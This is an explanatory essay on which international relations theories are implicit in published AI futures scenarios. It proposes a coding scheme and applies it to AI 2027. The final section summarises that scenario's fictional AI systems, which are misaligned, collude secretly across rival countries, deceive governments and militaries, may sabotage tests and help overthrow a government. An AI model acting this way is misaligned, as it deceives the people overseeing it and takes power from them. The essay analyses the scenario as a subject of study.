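# Implicit international relations theories in published AI futures scenarios

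## What do realism and institutionalism claim about states?

Scenarios about advanced artificial intelligence are accounts of how the technology might develop over the coming years and how governments, companies and the public might respond. Authors who include more than one powerful country in a scenario must decide how states behave. They may write governments that race each other, threaten each other into caution, or sign an agreement and keep it. Authors often make this choice without naming a theory of international relations, the academic field that studies how states deal with one another. A geopolitical prior is an assumption about states that a scenario starts from and does not argue for. Which priors do the published scenarios contain, and do their authors' training, employers and community ties predict them?

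An invented case shows how much a scenario's ending can depend on its prior about how governments behave, even when the AI system is the same. A company in one country trains an AI system that can do the work of several thousand weapons engineers, and a company in a rival country is six months behind. In one story, the rival's leaders decide that six months is long enough for their opponent to become unbeatable. They sabotage its data centres, the leading country hits back, and war follows. In another, the same leaders are just as frightened but offer to open their own data centres to inspectors if the other side does the same. The leading government prefers a limit it can check to a race it might lose, so it accepts, and the two countries sign a treaty.

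The views behind such stories correspond to academic theories that scholars were slow to apply to AI. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Tallberg, Erman and colleagues found that research on international AI regulation had mostly described the rules or advised on policy. They proposed that scholars explain those rules through power, interests, ideas and the influence of non-state actors. Roughly, realists give most weight to power, institutionalists to interests and constructivists to ideas.

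### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Theorists of all three schools begin with anarchy, which here means that states have no government above them to make and enforce laws, not that there is disorder. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained why anarchy causes trouble even among states that want only to keep what they have. No leader can bind a successor, so a peaceful neighbour may not stay peaceful. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer also make other states less safe, which is called the security dilemma. For example, Britain before the First World War needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do so also threatened every country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade.

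Leaders who overlook the dilemma make it worse. A government that thinks its own arms are plainly defensive will suspect anyone who objects to them. Jervis quotes the American secretary of state Dean Acheson, who told the Senate in 1949 that any nation complaining about the NATO treaty should recall the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. The opposite mistake can do more harm. British governments in the 1930s worried so much about needless conflict that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

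Jervis used two games to show how cooperation fails. In the stag hunt, a group of hunters can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts, and each prefers a share of the stag to any other outcome. But any hunter can leave to catch a rabbit alone, and then the others get nothing. The hunt can fail even though everyone has the same first choice, because a hunter who doubts the others will go after the rabbit, and voicing that doubt makes the others doubt too.

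The prisoner's dilemma is harsher because, in a single round, cheating is the better choice whatever the other player does. Each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates, and worst by cooperating while the other cheats, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Players who expect to meet many more times have a reason to cooperate, since cheating today can lead the other player to stop cooperating later.

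If two governments would each rather see both halt a dangerous AI project than win the race, they are in a stag hunt, and reassuring each other that they will halt may be enough. If each would most like to continue while the other halts, an agreement needs some way to catch and punish cheating.

### Structural realism and its two versions

Realism is a family of theories in which states have no common ruler and must provide for their own security, so power shapes outcomes. Older realists such as Hans Morgenthau traced the struggle for power to human nature. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), traced it to the structure of the international system, chiefly anarchy and the distribution of capabilities among states. In his account, states want only to survive, and they compete because of their position in the system, regardless of their rulers' character. His version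 is therefore called structural realism.

Realists expect weaker states to balance against a strong one by building up their own arms or allying against it. In a passage quoted in *The Security Curve and International Politics*, Waltz warned that too little strength may invite an attack, while too much may cause others to arm and join forces. Scholars disagree about how regularly this happens. Stephen Walt held that states balance against threats rather than power alone, and the historian Paul Schroeder denied that balancing is their most common response. An AI scenario in which the whole world unites against the leading country therefore makes a stronger claim than realism requires.

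Mearsheimer (1994), an offensive realist, argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that states want as much power as they can get. He reasoned from five assumptions: states live in anarchy, each has some ability to hurt the others, none can be certain what the others intend, all want to survive, and all think strategically about how to do so. None of these assumptions alone makes states aggressive, but together they give every state reason to fear the rest, to rely on itself and to seek a military advantage, since a bigger advantage means more safety. The best position is hegemony, in which one state is so much stronger than the others that its survival is almost certain.

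Offensive realism predicts that two rivals who could both build a powerful new technology will race to build it. The leader presses on because it wants a larger lead and has little reason to trust the other side's promises. The laggard tries to catch up, steal the technology or stop the leader, and may consider war if victory looks likely. Writers on AI call a lead large enough to overpower all rivals a "decisive strategic advantage". An offensive realist would expect any great power to seek such a lead if it believed it could get one.

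Defensive realists hold that states seek enough security to survive and that seeking more than that often backfires. Mearsheimer classed Waltz as a defensive realist. Jervis did not use the label in 1978, but he supplied much of the reasoning by asking when one state's security is compatible with another's. His answer depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. He combined these two conditions into four possible worlds.

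| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can often find compatible policies |
| Observers can tell them apart | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; arms purchases give warning | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous of these worlds, largely because its leaders believed that whoever struck first would win quickly, a belief that trenches and machine guns proved wrong. In Jervis's account, nuclear weapons were stabilizing because they allowed deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unbearable retaliation. Neither superpower could protect its cities, but each could keep enough weapons safe from a surprise attack to destroy the other in return. As a result, neither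 gained anything by striking first or had to match every missile the other built.

A defensive realist's forecast for two rivals and a powerful technology therefore depends on whether a state could survive being second. Both can wait if so, but even peaceful states will race if being second would be fatal. Jervis found a disagreement on this point in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two sides could have agreed entirely about how states behave and still reached opposite conclusions. AI also seems to do badly on Jervis's other condition, since the same data centre can be used for medical research and cyberattacks.

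Realists do not necessarily oppose arms control. Mearsheimer wrote that rivals can make deals that roughly reflect the distribution of power and address worries about cheating, and he cited the superpowers' arms control agreements during the Cold War. Jervis discussed an earlier case from 1922, when Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, except Hawaii. Each side kept the means to defend itself and gave up some of its ability to attack. An author who includes a treaty in a scenario may therefore still accept realism, and the author's reasons for expecting the treaty to last are better evidence of whether they do.

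### Institutionalism

Institutionalists argue that rules, monitoring and repeated dealings let self-interested states cooperate. An institution here is a set of rules that states negotiate among themselves, often with an organisation attached, and it has no power to command them. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, started from the idea that if conflict is the rule in world politics, lasting patterns of cooperation need explaining. Two years later, in *After Hegemony*, he set out to explain them from the realists' own premises, "adopting the realist model of rational egoism". Institutionalists assume states are as selfish as Waltz does but disagree with him about what selfish states can achieve, though readers often mistake institutionalism for a belief in the goodwill of governments.

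Institutionalists argue that if two rivals agree to limit the size of the AI systems they train, regular meetings and renewals divide one large risk into many small ones, so a government caught cheating loses the benefits of future rounds. If the two also have a trade agreement, the victim can retaliate there. Inspectors make violations more likely to be noticed and give the other side time to protect itself before the damage is serious. Standing rules also reduce the effort the parties spend on each new bargain. Jervis made a similar case for inspection and for splitting large transactions into small steps, but he added that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee what the other side will want later.

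Verification, the means by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it, is important here. Information is central to Keohane and Martin's argument in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995). Realists say that states in an uncertain world must plan for the worst. Keohane and Martin replied that doing so is expensive, and that a state with better information can more often safely avoid it.

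Critics doubt that this logic carries over from trade to weapons. A country cheated on tariffs loses money and can retaliate the next year, but a country cheated on arms may be defeated too quickly to retaliate, in which case the threat of retaliation deters nobody. Mearsheimer made this objection, citing the work of Charles Lipson. The objection is strong for AI if a lead of a few months would be decisive, and much weaker if leads are short-lived or a laggard can still defend itself. Keohane and Martin did not limit their theory to economics, but they expect cooperation only where states have significant common interests. Institutionalism therefore predicts that two rivals with a powerful technology will reach an agreement if both would gain from restraint and each can check on the other, and will race if either condition fails.

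### The dispute over relative gains

Even without the fear of cheating, states may reject a bargain because of relative gains, meaning what each gains compared with its rival. Two countries might both grow richer by sharing AI research, but one might still refuse because the other would grow richer faster and could spend the extra wealth on weapons.

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that institutionalists see the problem of cheating but miss the problem of unequal gains. The usual prisoner's dilemma leaves out the second problem because each player cares only about its own score. Mearsheimer adopted this criticism and cited studies of relations among friendly countries. Stephen Krasner had found that governments negotiating over international communications worried little about cheating and a great deal about who would gain more. Michael Mastanduno had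 found the same worry about unequal gains in American policy towards Japan, an ally, over fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. If allies compare gains in this way, rivals presumably do too, although Mearsheimer did not claim that this makes cooperation impossible.

Keohane conceded in 1993 that he had paid too little attention to how gains are divided. Two years later, he and Martin replied that relative gains matter a great deal in some conditions and hardly at all in others. They relied on Duncan Snidal, whose model suggested that such concerns seldom block cooperation when the total gains are large or when more than two states take part. When there are many states, one that refuses a good deal to hold back a rival falls behind the others. Keohane and Martin also argued that Grieco's point gives states a reason to use institutions. States that quarrel over the division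 of gains need a way to settle on one of several possible bargains, and they need figures on who is getting what. Institutions can provide both, for example by disclosing what each member spends on its forces.

Grieco had already challenged Snidal's model two years before that reply, in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange with Snidal and Robert Powell. He objected that the model's assumptions let Snidal avoid the problem. Powell argued that relative gains matter less when a state would lose more than it gained by attacking, and Mearsheimer observed that this explanation is itself a realist one. That seems right, and it considerably narrows the gap between realism and institutionalism.

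AI does not fit neatly into either position. Keohane and Martin granted that institutions will not matter when only two states exist and their interests conflict perfectly. A contest between two leading powers over a technology with military uses resembles that case more than most trade talks do. But the two powers' interests conflict perfectly only if neither fears an accident, a war or an AI system that nobody controls. A scenario's author can therefore make cooperation look natural or absurd by choosing which dangers the two governments share, without changing the theory of states.

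### Constructivism

Realists and institutionalists take what states want as given, while constructivists ask where those wants come from. *When “Old” Constructivism Was New* (2024) recounts the spread of constructivism in the 1990s. Its best-known statement is Wendt's *Anarchy is What States Make of it* (1992), which argues that the absence of a world government does not by itself determine whom a state fears. British missiles mean something different to the United States from Soviet ones because of what the countries have come to expect of each other. In this view, self-help, the habit of relying on nobody else for security, results from how states have dealt with one another and could change if they dealt with one another differently.

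Wendt accepted the realist description of the present world as competitive and disputed only the explanation, so his constructivism should not be mistaken for optimism. A constructivist would ask how two rivals with a powerful technology regard each other and whether contact between them is changing that. Governments that already see each other as enemies will see a new AI system as a threat, and they may confirm that view by acting on it. Years of shared safety work might teach them to see a common problem. The theory offers little guidance on how long this would take, which is a serious gap for scenarios that cover only a few years.

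Scholars of all three schools usually write about states as if each were a single actor. In an essay on arms control, Jervis noted that a framework built on anarchy directs attention to states and away from bureaucracies, interest groups and individuals. This matters for AI because, as Tallberg and colleagues pointed out, a handful of corporations do most of the development. The theories are therefore less suited to scenarios in which a company deceives its own government or writes that government's policy.

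### Four kinds of scenario document

A scenario's purpose affects what readers can infer from it about its authors' theory of states. A forecast scenario describes what its authors think is likely to happen, so if its governments race, the authors presumably expect governments to race. A recommendation scenario describes what its authors think should happen. If its governments sign a treaty, the authors want one and think it possible, but they may not expect it. The same person could write both kinds, with opposite endings, without changing any belief about world politics.

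Planners also write exploratory scenario sets, which describe several futures to test plans against without claiming which is likely. One future may follow offensive realism and another institutionalism, so no single future reveals what the planners believe. Their choice of futures still can. If no agreement ever holds in any of them, the planners have excluded institutionalism without arguing against it.

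In an exercise, people play governments or companies and decide what to do in a scenario. The designers choose the opening situation and the permitted moves. If a team playing a government launches a cyberattack, the decision may reflect the players' own view of states, time pressure, or rules that made attacking easy and negotiating slow.

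## How can a scenario's theory of world politics be identified from its text?

Realists and institutionalists can both write a story that ends in a treaty, so a reader has to identify the theory from the reasons an author gives for what governments do. Doing this consistently across many texts requires a fixed list of questions, rules for turning answers into labels, and a second reader to check the result. Political scientists have built such procedures for journal articles and leaders' speeches.

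### Coding articles and speeches

The Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project sorted journal articles by theory. In *The International Relations Discipline, 1980-2006*, Maliniak, Oakes and colleagues (2007) sampled the first and third issues of each year from 12 leading journals, which gave them about half of the relevant articles. They recorded 26 variables per article, including its paradigm, the broad school of theory it advanced. Coders chose from six labels: realist, liberal, Marxist, constructivist, non-paradigmatic (a coherent theory outside those four schools) and atheoretic (no theory). They counted institutionalism as part of liberalism, a wider school whose members also use domestic politics and private groups to explain what states want.

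Several of the project's rules suit scenarios too. Coders judged an article by its core assumptions and then by the causes it emphasised, not by the outcome it explained, because there are both realist and liberal theories of war. An article counted as realist only if power or anarchy was the key explanation. Coders also ignored the author's reputation. If Wendt, a constructivist, wrote an article arguing that the distribution of power affects the chance of war, they would label it realist. Where an article combined theories, they entered the more prominent one and noted the other separately.

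All the researchers first coded the same 100 articles in two trial rounds and discussed their differences. Two people then coded each article independently, and a senior coder settled any disagreement. The first two coders agreed 70 per cent of the time. That figure covers all the variables, including simple ones such as the number of authors, so agreement on paradigm alone may well have been lower.

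The project found that in 2006, half of the articles were non-paradigmatic and another 7 per cent had no theory, which left about 43 per cent for all four schools. American scholars surveyed that year thought realism and liberalism alone made up nearly 57 per cent of the literature. If specialists overestimate the schools in their own journals, a coder can easily overestimate them in stories by AI researchers. The coder therefore needs a label for texts that fit no school.

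Operational code analysis is a way of measuring a leader's beliefs about politics from speeches. Researchers ask whether the leader sees the world as friendly or hostile, how far the leader thinks people can predict and control events, and which mix of threats and offers the leader prefers. Walker, Schafer and Young (1999), in *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World*, studied 12 speeches by George H. W. Bush and eight by Bill Clinton, which they picked at random from speeches of at least 1,500 words. Coders noted whether each verb described the speaker's own side or someone else, then scored it on this scale:

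| Conflict | Score | Cooperation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish | −3 | Reward | +3 |
| Threaten | −2 | Promise | +2 |
| Oppose or resist | −1 | Appeal or support | +1 |

Coders trained for about six hours on average and started work only once their agreement reached 90 per cent. Agreement in later spot checks averaged about the same. The two presidents' beliefs were similar and fairly stable, although Clinton's were more flexible and cooperative. Bush described a more hostile world in 1991, the year of the Gulf War, than in his other years, which suggests that events can affect the scores.

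Other researchers have used the method to test labels from international relations theory. In *Chinese Strategic Culture and Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2007), Feng concluded that Chinese leaders were "defensive Confucian leaders" rather than the offensive realists many observers thought they were. In *Theodore Roosevelt and Woodrow Wilson as cultural icons of U.S. foreign policy* (2007), Walker and Schafer found both similarities and differences in the beliefs of two presidents whom Americans often treat as opposites. Software can now do the scoring, and leadeR's guide *Operational Code Analysis (OCA)* explains how to compute the ten standard indices from a text.

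The method works less well for scenarios than for essays in which authors argue in their own voice, because most verbs in a story describe what characters do. A story about a war will score as hostile even if its author thinks governments could easily have avoided the war. Verb scores also leave out motives, which matter most here. "The government complied" gets the same score whether the government feared inspectors or missiles.

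### Classifications of the AI debate

Writers on AI strategy mostly classify each other by their beliefs about the technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) divides experts by what they expect from AI, especially from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work.

- **Dominance:** whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage and will be able to keep the AI under control.
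- **Extinction:** people will probably lose control of superintelligence, which will kill them or permanently disempower them.
- **Replacement:** AI will take over much of the work that people do, but it will not overturn the economy or let one country overpower the rest.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) wanted to help a polarized debate produce concrete strategies, more than to classify its participants. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most cognitive work.) They argued that to benefit from AI, humanity needs both a way for people to coexist with AI while keeping meaningful agency, and a global security architecture that keeps competing actors stable enough to build that coexistence. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version of the paper for a research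 centre at Fudan University, described the debate as between people who want rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat. RAND's *Framing the Challenge*, a page from its centre on the geopolitics of AGI, lists timelines, capabilities and risks as the usual points of disagreement.

None of these accounts sorts people by how they expect states to behave. Of two people who both expect extinction, one may think the shared danger will lead rivals to accept inspectors, and the other that they will race anyway. Dominance comes closest to a theory of states, because an offensive realist would expect the winner to use its lead to shut down every other AI programme. Yet Amadori and colleagues found that some adherents hope a winning group of democracies would offer its rivals a deal. RAND's security architecture also fits more than one theory, since its stability could come from deterrence,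 inspections or common norms, each of which belongs to a different one.

The categories also overlap. Amadori and colleagues acknowledged that many experts who mainly expect dominance also see a significant chance of catastrophe. A coder should therefore record a scenario's assumptions about technology separately from its assumptions about states, so that later analysis can examine which of them drive the plot.

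### Six questions for a scenario

The scheme below applies TRIP's focus on causes to stories. It is new, and nobody has measured how well independent coders agree when using it. A coder lists the scenario's premises about governments, answers the six questions and quotes a passage to support each answer.

| Question | Answer that counts for realism | Answer that counts for institutionalism | Answer that counts for constructivism |
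|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | States, each as a single actor | States, often through organisations they have set up | States whose identities come from their dealings with others |
| What do they want? | Dominance (offensive) or survival (defensive) | Wealth, safety or other benefits that rivals can share | Whatever their view of themselves and others leads them to want |
| Do they count relative gains? | Yes, above all when falling behind is dangerous | Only in some conditions | More with enemies than with friends |
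| Do they reach agreements? | Sometimes, on terms that match their power | Yes, if both gain and each can check on the other | Yes, if they have come to trust each other |
| What makes agreements hold? | Force, or the threat of it | Monitoring, rules and the prospect of future dealings | Shared beliefs |
| Can their interests change? | No, though the balance of power can | No, though information and incentives can | Yes, through ideas and contact |

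The last two questions deserve the most weight, because the theories differ most clearly on them. The fourth deserves little, since all three theories allow for agreements. The first mainly tests whether the theories apply at all. If the outcome depends on a company deceiving its own government, or on one president's temper, the right label may be "none of the three".

Coders can easily get the last question wrong. If a government stops racing after an accident with an AI system, its interests may not have changed. It may still want to survive and have learned that racing puts its survival at risk. Constructivism requires a deeper change, such as a government no longer regarding its rival as an enemy.

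Many scenarios will need a mixed code. For example, a scenario might include two great powers that behave as offensive realists expect and a group of allies held together by rules. The coder can enter a main label and a secondary one, as the TRIP coders did, and record the passages that support each. If the text doesn't address a question, the coder should write "unclear" rather than guess from the rest of the story. The coder should also note whether the author argues for a premise, because only an unargued premise is a geopolitical prior.

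Coders should work without seeing the authors' names where possible. A coder who knows that a scenario's author once worked at the Pentagon may read realism into the text. Any later comparison of authors' backgrounds with their theories would then partly measure the coder's expectations.

### Why forecasts and recommendations need separate codes

Two scenarios with different endings can share a theory of world politics. Suppose an author publishes a forecast in which two governments race because neither can see inside the other's data centres, and a year later publishes a recommendation in which inspectors solve that problem and the race stops. Both documents rest on the institutionalist premise that rivals will restrain themselves if each can check on the other. A coder who went by the endings would label the forecast realist and the recommendation institutionalist, and might conclude that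 the author had changed theories.

The six questions therefore need slightly different handling in forecasts and recommendations. What governments do in a forecast is evidence of what the author expects, but in a recommendation the safeguards are more informative than the treaty itself. An author whose plan relies on inspectors and sealed chips expects governments to cheat if nobody is watching, while one who relies on the threat of air strikes expects inspection alone to fail. Some documents change from forecast to recommendation partway through, and a coder should code each part separately.

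### An invented example

The following passage is invented:

> By spring, American AI systems are designing their own successors. China's leaders conclude that within a year they will be unable to defend their country, and they threaten to blockade Taiwan. The US government proposes a pause. Each government lets the other install monitors in its largest data centres, and the pause lasts two years, because each side knows it would detect cheating within days and could restart its own programme at once.

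The actors in this passage are states, and China's leaders want their country to survive. They care about relative gains because they fear the American lead. These answers suggest defensive realism. The governments reach an agreement, which does not by itself identify the theory. The agreement holds because of monitoring and because each side can answer cheating in kind, which is an institutionalist explanation. Neither government's interests change. The passage's main label is institutionalist and its secondary label is defensive realist. What the United States wants stays "unclear".

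Changing only the last sentence can change the passage's main label. The passage would be mainly realist if the pause lasted because American submarines could destroy any Chinese data centre that restarted. It would be mainly constructivist if the pause lasted because two years of joint safety work had led each government to stop seeing the other as an enemy.

### Measuring agreement between coders

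A single coder's labels may reflect little more than that person's habits, so a second coder should label the same premises independently. The simplest check is the share on which they agree, but coders with only a few labels to choose from will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

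Suppose two coders label 20 premises and agree on 16, an observed agreement of 0.80. Each labels 12 premises realist and 8 institutionalist. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have chosen realist for 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the premises and institutionalist for 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved, here (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

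The correction matters most when one label dominates. If each coder had called 18 of the 20 premises realist and they had still agreed on 16, chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. This could easily happen with AI scenarios if most of them feature a race. TRIP's 70 per cent and the 90 per cent that Walker and colleagues reported are not directly comparable, because neither figure is corrected for chance and the two teams used different categories.

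Twenty premises are also too few to estimate kappa precisely. In the first example, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95, so the coders' true reliability could be anywhere from poor to excellent. A single short scenario may not contain enough premises for a narrower interval, in which case coders would have to pool premises from several scenarios.

### Mistaking a plot device for a theory

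Kappa cannot detect an error that both coders make, and the most likely shared error is reading a theory into a plot device. Suppose that, halfway through a story, spies from the lagging country steal the leading country's best AI system. The author may have included the theft only because the next chapter needed two evenly matched rivals, but a coder could count it as evidence of realism on the grounds that states steal technology to avoid falling behind. Two coders who took the same course in international relations could both make this mistake and record perfect agreement.

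The coder can look for a reason for the theft in the text or in the author's notes. If the author explains that no great power could accept second place, the theft is based on a premise about states. If there is no explanation, the coder can imagine the story without the theft, for instance with the lagging country catching up through its own research. If both governments would still behave as before, the story does not depend on a belief about theft. Later events can also help, because a government that steals, sabotages and breaks promises whenever it falls behind is much better evidence of a premise about states than a single theft that is convenient for the plot.

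It can also be a mistake to dismiss an event as only a plot device, because authors tend to choose devices they find believable. An author who uses espionage to close a gap between rivals, when a research exchange would have worked as well, may be revealing something about how they think states behave. The safest approach is to mark such events as doubtful and label the scenario twice, once with them and once without. If the label changes, the text is not enough to identify its author's theory.

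## What does AI 2027 assume about the United States and China?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story, told mostly month by month, in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds superintelligence while a fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, follows close behind. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, people survive, but a small American committee controls the most powerful AI. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. The same team has since published *AI 2040*, in which the two countries sign a verified deal.

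### How the authors wrote it

The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". Its writers started from the present and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and began again many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

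*AI 2027* is a forecast scenario, but its two endings are different kinds of evidence. The authors wrote the race ending first because they found it most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they asked which path from the same branching point would most likely leave people in control. They recommend neither as a plan. The race ending is therefore the better guide to how they expected governments to behave. Where governments behave the same way in both endings, the assumption behind that behaviour is probably one the authors hold firmly.

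AI 2027 has supplements on computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress, the goals AI systems might have, and security. It has none on how governments behave, so readers have to find those assumptions in the story. One coder, who knew who wrote the scenario, assigned the labels below in a single reading, and no second coder has checked them.

### The race up to August 2027

In AI 2027, China joins the AI race late, and realists would call most of its response balancing. In mid-2026 it has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The general secretary of the Communist Party distrusts software companies and prefers manufacturing, but party hawks warn him that he can no longer ignore the race, and he begins to nationalise AI research. Companies immediately start sharing their findings, and over the next year the best researchers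 join a single collective under DeepCent. More than 80 per cent of new chips go to one guarded site at a nuclear power plant. Some party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips.

In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's newest system. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in return, but they do little damage because China has cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan.

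China's theft of Agent-2 could be a plot device that keeps the race close, although AI 2027 does give a reason for it. China's weaker AI systems are slowing its research and leaving it further behind. Without the theft, DeepCent would be further back, and the Americans who later argue that there is no time to slow down would have a weaker case. But both governments would still want the same things, so the theft has very little bearing on which international relations theory the scenario fits.

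In AI 2027, American companies have 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power by August 2027, and China has 10 per cent. OpenBrain alone has 20 per cent. China's DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, but the gap is likely to grow, because AI is speeding up American research 25-fold and Chinese research tenfold. Officials in both capitals conclude that small differences in AI will soon become critical differences in military power. American defence officials ask whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless".

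The White House believes it must keep going or "catastrophically lose to China". It tightens controls on chip exports and prepares to hand other companies' data centres to OpenBrain if the American lead is in danger. It also asks the Pentagon to plan an attack on Chinese data centres as a last resort. In Beijing, doves suggest another theft and hawks want action against Taiwan.

These beliefs put both countries in the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds, where even governments that want only security will race. So the race alone doesn't show whether the authors lean towards offensive or defensive realism. Their treatment of arms control is better evidence.

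### The treaty that the leader refuses

In AI 2027, American diplomats consider in August 2027 what an AI arms control treaty might look like, and whether the United States and China could halt research together if someone found evidence of an AI system escaping control. Large data centres are hard to hide, and nuclear treaties offer a starting point for negotiations, but officials prefer to extend the American lead. China has an interest in a treaty because it is losing, but its approaches to American diplomats "lead nowhere".

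AI 2027 offers almost no argument for this refusal. It presents refusing as what a government in the lead would naturally do, and this is the clearest geopolitical assumption in the document. The assumption is open to dispute, since the United States accepted limits in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 even though it was stronger than Japan. A scenario modeled on that case might have had the White House use its lead to get good terms.

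Allies have little influence in the story. OpenBrain has promised to show its systems to AISI, a British government institute that tests AI, before deploying them. But the company counts only outside release as deployment, so the British learn nothing about the systems it uses internally. In August, Washington gives its closest intelligence partners limited access to Agent-3, the successor to the stolen system, to build goodwill in case of a conflict. By October, foreign allies realise they have been seeing obsolete models. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. This is the closest the story comes to a coalition against the leading state, but it achieves nothing. Apart from China, none of its members has an AI programme that could threaten the American lead.

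### The race ending

In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks evidence that Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest system, is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes six to four to keep using it.

A month later, China's general secretary offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. He understands that the United States could use advanced AI to bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with evidence that the AI systems themselves may be dangerous. Most of the American public supports negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees, and the race continues.

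The two governments make a deal in 2029, after AI systems in each country have persuaded their own side's military that the other is building terrifying weapons, and both countries have armed heavily. They agree to stop arming and to replace their AI systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. But the American and Chinese AI systems have struck a bargain with each other, and Consensus-1 has their goals instead. International monitors check that the United States replaces its old AI, and China follows a similar procedure. These checks let each government verify that the other is complying, but not that the new AI is safe.

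### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a safer system, but loses its lead. To protect the company, the president has five trailing American companies sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total to 50 per cent. China now fears that it could never catch up. It wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it cannot get one.

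In December 2027 diplomats discuss five options: doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI development, merging the two countries' research, and setting up an international regulator. Both countries have already worked on the technology needed to enforce an agreement. But they do nothing, because neither wants to look as if it is giving in and neither believes the technology can guarantee the other's honesty.

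An appendix explains how verification might work. The simplest method, switching the chips off and letting inspectors confirm it, would be extremely costly. Alternatively, each country could fit its chips with devices that report what the chips are doing, in sealed boxes that the other country helps to design and install. Each would assume that the other had hidden a few data centres, but AI research needs so much computing power that a small secret site could not compete with large monitored ones. The AI systems in the story are confident that such a scheme could work if both governments were willing. AI 2027 thus accepts much of the institutionalist account of how rivals could check on each other, but does not expect governments to trust the checks in time.

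In February 2028, OpenBrain's AI describes three strategies to the president. The United States could hold back and let China overtake it, race until it can crush China, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. The president chooses to race, a strategy AI 2027 calls "We win, they lose". The reasoning is that China might not go to war, and that if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before the war turns nuclear. Fear is a poor explanation for this choice, because a deal would have lowered the risk of war. The passage is the document's strongest evidence of offensive realism.

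A summit in June 2028 fails because of distrust. American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2, China's newest system, is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They agree to run American tests themselves, but they use older AI systems and find nothing wrong. The Americans suspect that DeepCent-2 has sabotaged the tests.

AI systems then make the deal that people could not. In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, its American counterpart, and admits that it does not care about China. The two divide the resources of space roughly according to power, so Safer-4 gets most of them. They also draft a decoy treaty that gives both governments nearly everything they want. Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole arrangement, Chinese leaders hear only about the decoy, and both governments accept.

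The treaty holds because both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, whose first duty here is to enforce the terms. They replace them gradually and at the same pace, so neither can gain an advantage by backing out. Jervis recommended splitting large transactions into small steps for much the same reason. Once most of the chips have been replaced, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat its own AI systems.

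Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that this arrangement removes the need for trust. It does so by ending anarchy between the two countries, since something above both governments can now make them obey. A treaty of this kind is weak evidence for institutionalism, a theory of cooperation without a common ruler. The treaty also doesn't lead to a lasting balance between equals, because in 2030 AI systems help overthrow the Chinese government, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is clearly controlled by the United States.

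### Answers to the six questions

| Question | Answer in the scenario | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Two governments, though company leaders and AI systems influence them heavily | Partly realist |
| What do they want? | China wants to survive; the United States wants to stay ahead and later to win | Defensive realist for China, offensive realist for the United States |
| Do they count relative gains? | Yes; both track months of lead and shares of computing power | Realist |
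| Do they reach agreements? | Only after AI systems have taken over the bargaining | Realist, but weak evidence |
| What makes agreements hold? | An AI that enforces the terms, with monitoring while both sides install it | Realist, with an institutionalist element |
| Can their interests change? | No; China's government falls without changing its mind | Realist |

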